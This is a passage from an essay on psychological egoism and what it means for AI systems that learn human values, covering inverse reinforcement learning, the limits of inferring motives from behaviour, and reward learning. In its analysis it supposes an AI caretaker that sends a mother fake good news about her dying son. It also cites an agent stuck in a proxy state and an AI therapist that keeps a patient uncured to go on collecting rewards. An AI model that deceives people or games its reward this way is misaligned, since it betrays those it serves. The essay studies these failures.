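As Moran notes, people can feel satisfied when they only *think* they got what they wanted. The pill would give the mother that feeling without fulfilling her desire for her son to live.

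In *The Stamp Collector*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2015) tells a story about a robot that always takes whichever option gets it the most stamps. Philosophers in the story discover that the robot has only a model of the world, built from its sensors, and conclude that it must really be trying to increase a stamp counter inside its head. Soares explains that this doesn't follow, because the robot can use its model to predict how many stamps each action will produce and pick the one with the most.

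An engineer could also build a robot that tries to increase its counter. A simple way to tell the two robots apart is to offer to raise the counter without providing any stamps. The robot in the story refuses. The philosophers decide that refusing must have a lot of "stampyness," which is the same mistake the egoist makes by attributing the mother's sacrifice to the importance of her decision.

### What an egoist can still say

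Yudkowsky's argument works against egoists who switch from outcomes to actions. An egoist who refers only to states of mind makes no type error and can still explain why the mother pushed her son. Perhaps she could not have borne the grief. If standing by had a utility of −1,000 instead of 10, pushing, at 0, would be the better choice. A commenter on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* made roughly this reply, saying that the mother believes she would never recover from her son's death and her guilt at not saving him, and perhaps that her last moments will be happier if she is saving him.

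This reply explains the sacrifice but not why she would turn down the pill, which still scores 100. But real mothers have no such pill, so a real sacrifice can't show which kind of mother made it. Yudkowsky's story is therefore open to Sober and Wilson's objection to Butler, that a desire for something else could still be a means to one's own pleasure. Many parents would probably say they would refuse the pill, but this is weak evidence for the same reason as the answers about the stubbed toe.

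The egoist could say that the mother pushed because the thought of saving her son pleased her most, and that the thought of taking the pill disgusted her. This may well be true, but she has the pleasant thought *before* she acts, so she doesn't need to push him to get it. The pleasure could help cause her to act while her goal is still for him to live.

Or the egoist could mean that she pushes him to get one last moment of joy. That motive is selfish and involves no type error. But in the example, the moment would have to be worth more to her than the happy belief the pill would give her, which is worth 100. This is possible, but the egoist would need evidence for it besides the fact that she pushed.

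The pill also can't rule out every kind of egoism, because egoists don't have to be hedonists. A mother might refuse it because she wants to *be* a good mother, not just feel like one. That desire is about herself, even though it isn't for a state of mind. A better test of this motive would be to let a passerby save the boy, which should satisfy her if she wants him to live but not if she wants to be his rescuer.

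### Whether people have terminal values

Real people may not know what they value as exactly as the two mothers in the example do. Yudkowsky concedes that the human brain "does not strongly type the distinction" between terminal and instrumental moral beliefs, so "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to realize that reducing crime is not a terminal value either, but matters because of its effects on people's lives and happiness. An opponent of the ban may value freedom for its own sake or for what it leads to. Yudkowsky thinks people can find out which of their values are terminal only through difficult and error-prone investigation.

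Yudkowsky's simple decision system has no instrumental values, because each action leads directly to an outcome. They appear once the system includes the causes in between. If one state of affairs usually leads to a desired outcome, a planner can save effort by aiming for that state. Yudkowsky regards this as a shortcut to abandon whenever it stops working. For example, people who want to get into their car to buy chocolate don't rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would let them in.

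Humans may not abandon such shortcuts so readily. The reader who defended egoism also suggested that the mother might be so used to helping her son that she continues even when it no longer benefits her. But this doesn't help the egoist much, because her desire to help isn't instrumental if it no longer depends on her believing that she benefits. Another reader thought that strong instrumental values turn into terminal ones fairly easily in humans.

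Someone else questioned whether people have terminal values at all, using the example of a chess program that looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Unless the game ends there, those positions are special only because the program stops calculating at them. People care about what happens even after their own deaths, so perhaps their "terminal" values are likewise just the points at which they stop asking what comes next. *Terminal Value*, a LessWrong wiki entry by the users JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, last updated in 2014, states that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. It adds that human values often contradict one another and change over a lifetime.

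These doubts are a problem for egoism as well as altruism. Both are claims about ultimate desires, so if people have no clear ultimate desires, neither is clearly true. Yudkowsky's point about the type error still holds, because it depends only on the difference between outcomes and actions. Experiments like Batson's also remain useful, since they can show that people's concern for others doesn't depend on a particular benefit to themselves, whether or not that concern counts as a terminal value.

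Luke Muehlhauser relied mainly on these experiments in a later LessWrong post on whether people act only from selfish motives, and concluded that they probably don't. One of the experiments he described tested whether people want to be the rescuer. Batson's team told students that they would probably get to do a task that would spare another student some electric shocks. Half then learned that they would not do the task. In each group, half also learned that the other student would escape the shocks anyway, by chance.

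If people help for the reward of having helped, only students who had spared someone the shocks should have felt better afterwards. But the results favored Batson's prediction that students who felt empathy would feel better whenever the other student escaped the shocks, even if they had not helped. This is good evidence that they did not just want the reward of having helped. It can't show whether they cared about the other student or about getting good news, since even a mother who would take the pill would be glad to hear that her son was safe.

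## How the assumption of selfishness affects machines that learn human values

If psychological hedonism were true, people would ultimately want only one kind of thing, and a designer could try to give a machine that one goal. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky lists *Fake Selfishness* and *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* among the posts he had to write before he could explain what is wrong with giving a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, a single simple goal. He adds that happiness is one of the simple goals he hears proposed more often.

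### A single goal

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (22 November 2007), Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would never take them, even if they were far more fun than doing science. He wants the discovery to be real, and he also wants someone to enjoy it. A beautiful screensaver that nobody ever sees, running in a closed room, has no value to him.

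The view he rejects is broader than egoism, since someone who values only happiness can still value other people's happiness. He argues that reducing all values to happiness would require showing that happiness is the only consequence people ever care about, not just the most important one. He credits this point to Sober and Wilson.

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky discusses people who want a superintelligence to maximize complexity. When asked about a mother's love for her children, they reply that the relationship is complex, so the machine would encourage it. Yudkowsky objects that a machine searching for complexity would go on to look for something more complex. He adds that people who defend complexity because it leads to parental love must actually value parental love. He compares their defense to "giving a prosocial argument in favor of selfishness."

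Yudkowsky thinks people have many values that don't derive from one another. Leaving one out of a superintelligence's goals could be disastrous. The machine might give people everything they want except control over their own lives, as in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands."

He treats it as a known fact that a mother's love isn't derived from any other value, which is more than Batson's experiments can establish. But his case against a single goal doesn't depend on that claim. Egoists who think people ultimately want health and power as well as pleasure would also have several goals to specify. Only hedonists would have a single goal, and it would still be hard to specify. A commenter on a later rerun of *Fake Utility Functions*, who values only happiness, admits there is no known way to calculate how happy a given system is. The designer would also have to decide how to weigh one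 person's pleasure against another's, and a theory of motivation can't settle that.

### Learning from behavior

Designers can have a machine infer human values instead of writing the values down themselves. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. A program observes someone's behavior and treats it as the best way to maximize some unknown *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation or action. The program then searches for a reward function that would produce the same behavior, or something close to it.

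"Reward" is as neutral here as "utility." A reward function can depend on whether a child is alive as easily as on how his mother feels, so the method doesn't imply egoism. But a designer can build egoism in by choosing which reward functions the program considers. Suppose it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing an action *A*:

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A)}$$

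If a program considers only reward functions about a person's own good, it starts by giving zero probability to the hypothesis that she cares about someone else. Multiplying zero by anything gives zero, so no sacrifice she makes can change that probability. If she dies saving her son, the program will settle on whichever selfish motive fits best, such as an extreme fear of grief.

This could change what the machine does for her. Suppose a mother is traveling while an AI system looks after her sick son. It can get him a treatment with a 90% chance of saving him and report the result honestly, or it can let him die and send her fake good news that she will certainly believe. The machine scores 100 if she gets what it infers she wants, and 0 otherwise.

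If the machine assumes that the mother only wants to *believe* that her son is well, treatment scores 90 and fake news scores 100. The two options would be equally good only if the treatment were certain to work. If the machine instead assigns a probability *q* to the hypothesis that she wants him to *be* well, treatment still scores 90, but fake news scores 100 × (1 − *q*), so treatment is better whenever *q* is above 10%. The threshold depends on the invented scores, but the machine can choose treatment without being sure that the mother is an altruist.

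### How much one act of help reveals

Batson's experiment with Elaine illustrates how such a machine might learn. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses about a student, that she wants to relieve her own distress or that she wants to relieve Elaine's. To estimate roughly how likely she is to help under each hypothesis, it uses the helping rates of the low-empathy students for the first and of the high-empathy students for the second.

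If the student helps when escape is difficult, the probability that she wants to relieve Elaine's distress becomes 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.64), or about 56%. If she helps when escape is easy, it becomes 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.18), or about 83%. These are the results for helping and refusing:

| | Probability if she helps | Probability if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult escape | 56% | 33% |
| Easy escape | 83% | 10% |

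The machine learns more when escape is easy because the two motives then predict different behavior.

These rates don't strictly measure motives, because Batson's team could not observe what any student ultimately wanted. Some low-empathy students may have cared about her, and some high-empathy students may have helped on principle, a motive that this machine's model leaves out. Using the rates as if each group had a single motive assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test. The result is also fragile, since the 83% would be 77% if one more low-empathy student had helped when escape was easy.

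### Why behavior is not enough

Even a complete record of someone's behavior would not be enough to identify their motives, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A machine sees only the resulting behavior, π:

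$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function can exactly explain a person's observed behavior if it is paired with the right planner, the process that turns goals into actions. For example, everything a mother does when she saves her son is consistent with her loving him and planning well, but also with her wanting him dead and always choosing the worst way to get what she wants.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to distinguish the loving mother from the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both takes little extra code, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

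Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are useless. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and assumes that the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so nobody ever makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss egoism, but this explanation closely resembles the egoist's claim that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is doing what he most wants. Both fit any behavior, so neither helps predict what a person will do next.

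Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these useless ones. They support this with evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational. They conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they reason. It can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. One of them could be that people sometimes want things for the sake of others.

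Later work has made the limits more precise. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same records of a person but have different best actions. Any procedure based only on those records must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the worlds, however long the records are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to get what they want. If a machine assumes only that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero, it can learn which action they prefer in each situation, but in general nothing more about their preferences. To know whether a mother would accept fake good news, a machine may need to know how she ranks options she has never taken.

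A machine can still act sensibly without knowing which motive is correct. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose that it consider every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the action with the best worst-case score. In the example of the mother and her sick son, this favors treatment, which scores at least 90, over fake news, which could score 0.

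### Means and ends

A machine can also misjudge whether someone wants a thing for its own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, an AI assistant should cook them more often. If she likes ice cream but eats vegetables, which she dislikes, for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

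They show how harmful this confusion can be with a model that has three states:

1. A *common* state, with a reward of 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step.
2. An *instrumental* state, with a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
3. A *terminal* state, with a large reward *M*. It always leads back to the common state.

The best policy is to keep moving. Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1%. An agent that keeps moving gets an average reward of about 0.97 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 5 because it leads to something good. With that reward, moving earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

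Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this model. They describe the mistaken reward function as a mixture of each state's true reward and its *value*, which also includes the rewards the state is likely to lead to. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent gets stuck if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also show how a common method of learning from human choices can cause the error. People choosing between two short sequences of events consider where each one leads, but the method assumes they consider only the rewards within each one. When people compare single steps from the same starting point, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. In the three-state model, this leads to the worst policy even if *M* is only slightly above 1 and ε is small.

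Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others, in which an agent learned a reward function for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent has to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute but never cures the patient, because a cure would end the small rewards it receives. They acknowledge that their theorems about this failure cover only the three-state model, and that real learned rewards probably won't fit their exact definition.

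Egoism is a claim about which desires are means and which are ends, so their paper is relevant to it even though egoism isn't its subject. A machine that wrongly treats a mother's concern for her son as a means to her own happiness makes the opposite of the mistake they study. It may then look for an easier way to make her happy than helping her son.

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, wants machines to learn how people's values depend on one another. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as the sum of its intrinsic value, *r*, and its expected impact on other outcomes:

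$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, even though its intrinsic value is 0. A program that only records that she likes being vaccinated can't infer that she would also welcome another way to avoid the flu.

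In this notation, egoism is the claim that *r* is zero for everything except a person's own good. Altruists think that *r* is also above zero for some outcomes that are good for others. De Font-Reaulx does not draw this connection, but he says that human values would be relatively easy to predict if they depended only on pleasure and pain. He thinks they are fairly predictable anyway. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

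De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex, but his argument shows only that people derive many of their values from more basic ones. It does not rule out Yudkowsky's view, because there could still be many basic values, including concern for particular people.

### Models that include concern for others

Most alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people want, leaves these questions open. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% did not define or describe "values," 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximization. They argue that this framework commits researchers to a single kind of value, such as pleasure. That doesn't follow. Yudkowsky points out that a utility function can have any number of terms, and some of those terms can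 be about other people.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, include such a term in a model of people or machines playing a game. Each player *i* has an intrinsic reward *r*, which depends on the situation and the player's own action, and a level of altruism λ. In a group of *n* players, the total reward is:

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

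A player with a λ of 0 ignores everyone else's reward. A λ of 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as the player's own, and a negative λ means the player wants others to do badly.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching a single group isn't enough to recover the intrinsic rewards, even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is. Seeing the same players in different groups helps, because a wrong explanation that fits one group may fail in another. In the best case, one extra player and three groups are enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. They tested their methods on randomly generated games and on a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* with antisocial chefs, and report accurately recovering both rewards and altruism. When they used estimates that did not separate rewards from altruism, their attempts to create altruistic behavior sometimes produced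 hostile behavior.

The model assumes that players are equally altruistic toward everyone, but most parents care more about their own children than about other people. It also assumes that players know one another's intrinsic rewards. If they can also see everything that happens in the game, a player who wants others to do well behaves exactly like one who wants to *believe* that others are doing well. So although the model can measure how much weight people give to others, it can't show whether that concern is ultimate.

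Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed the assumption that agents can see one another's rewards. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward and uses that prediction to estimate how well the others are doing. They tested this in three games in which selfish behavior hurts the group. In one, agents have to clean a river so that apples keep growing, but get no direct reward for cleaning. When agents disliked inequality, groups that estimated one another's rewards produced more in total than groups that could see the true rewards, and their worst-off agent ended up with more than twice as much.

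These agents had similar tastes in the main experiments, so one agent's reward was a good guide to another's. When tastes differ, an agent estimates what *it* would enjoy in the other's place, so it may give the other agent things that agent doesn't want.

### When assuming kindness misleads

A machine that assumed everyone was benevolent would also make mistakes. It would have wrongly predicted that most of the low-empathy students who could walk away from Elaine would help her. Someone who gives to charity for recognition would be unhappy with an assistant that made all the gifts anonymous. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that choosing a career over relationships looks the same whether a person is ambitious or under social pressure. They want models of value to include people's reasons, and to represent commitments to others better than current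 methods do.

Even if a machine correctly learns that people care about one another, adding up their wishes can count some people's welfare twice. In another invented example, a hospital has one dose of a painkiller, which would give Ann 5 units of relief and Ben 6. Ann's mother cares about Ann's relief as much as Ann does, while Ben has no family. If the machine adds up everyone's wishes, giving the dose to Ann scores 5 + 5 = 10 and giving it to Ben scores 6. Ann gets the dose because her mother loves her, although it would relieve Ben more. Counting all wishes would also include malicious ones, so an enemy of Ben's could reduce his chances further.

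The machine could avoid this by counting only what each person gains for themselves, which is one reason to separate intrinsic rewards from altruism, as Villin and Dimitrakakis do. But if seeing Ann recover would also spare her mother 2 units of worry, Ann's side has a total of 5 + 2 = 7, and giving Ann the dose does the most good. The machine therefore has to distinguish what the mother wants for Ann from what she would gain herself. An egoistic model would treat all of the mother's concern as a wish for her own good, and could count all 5 units as her own welfare.
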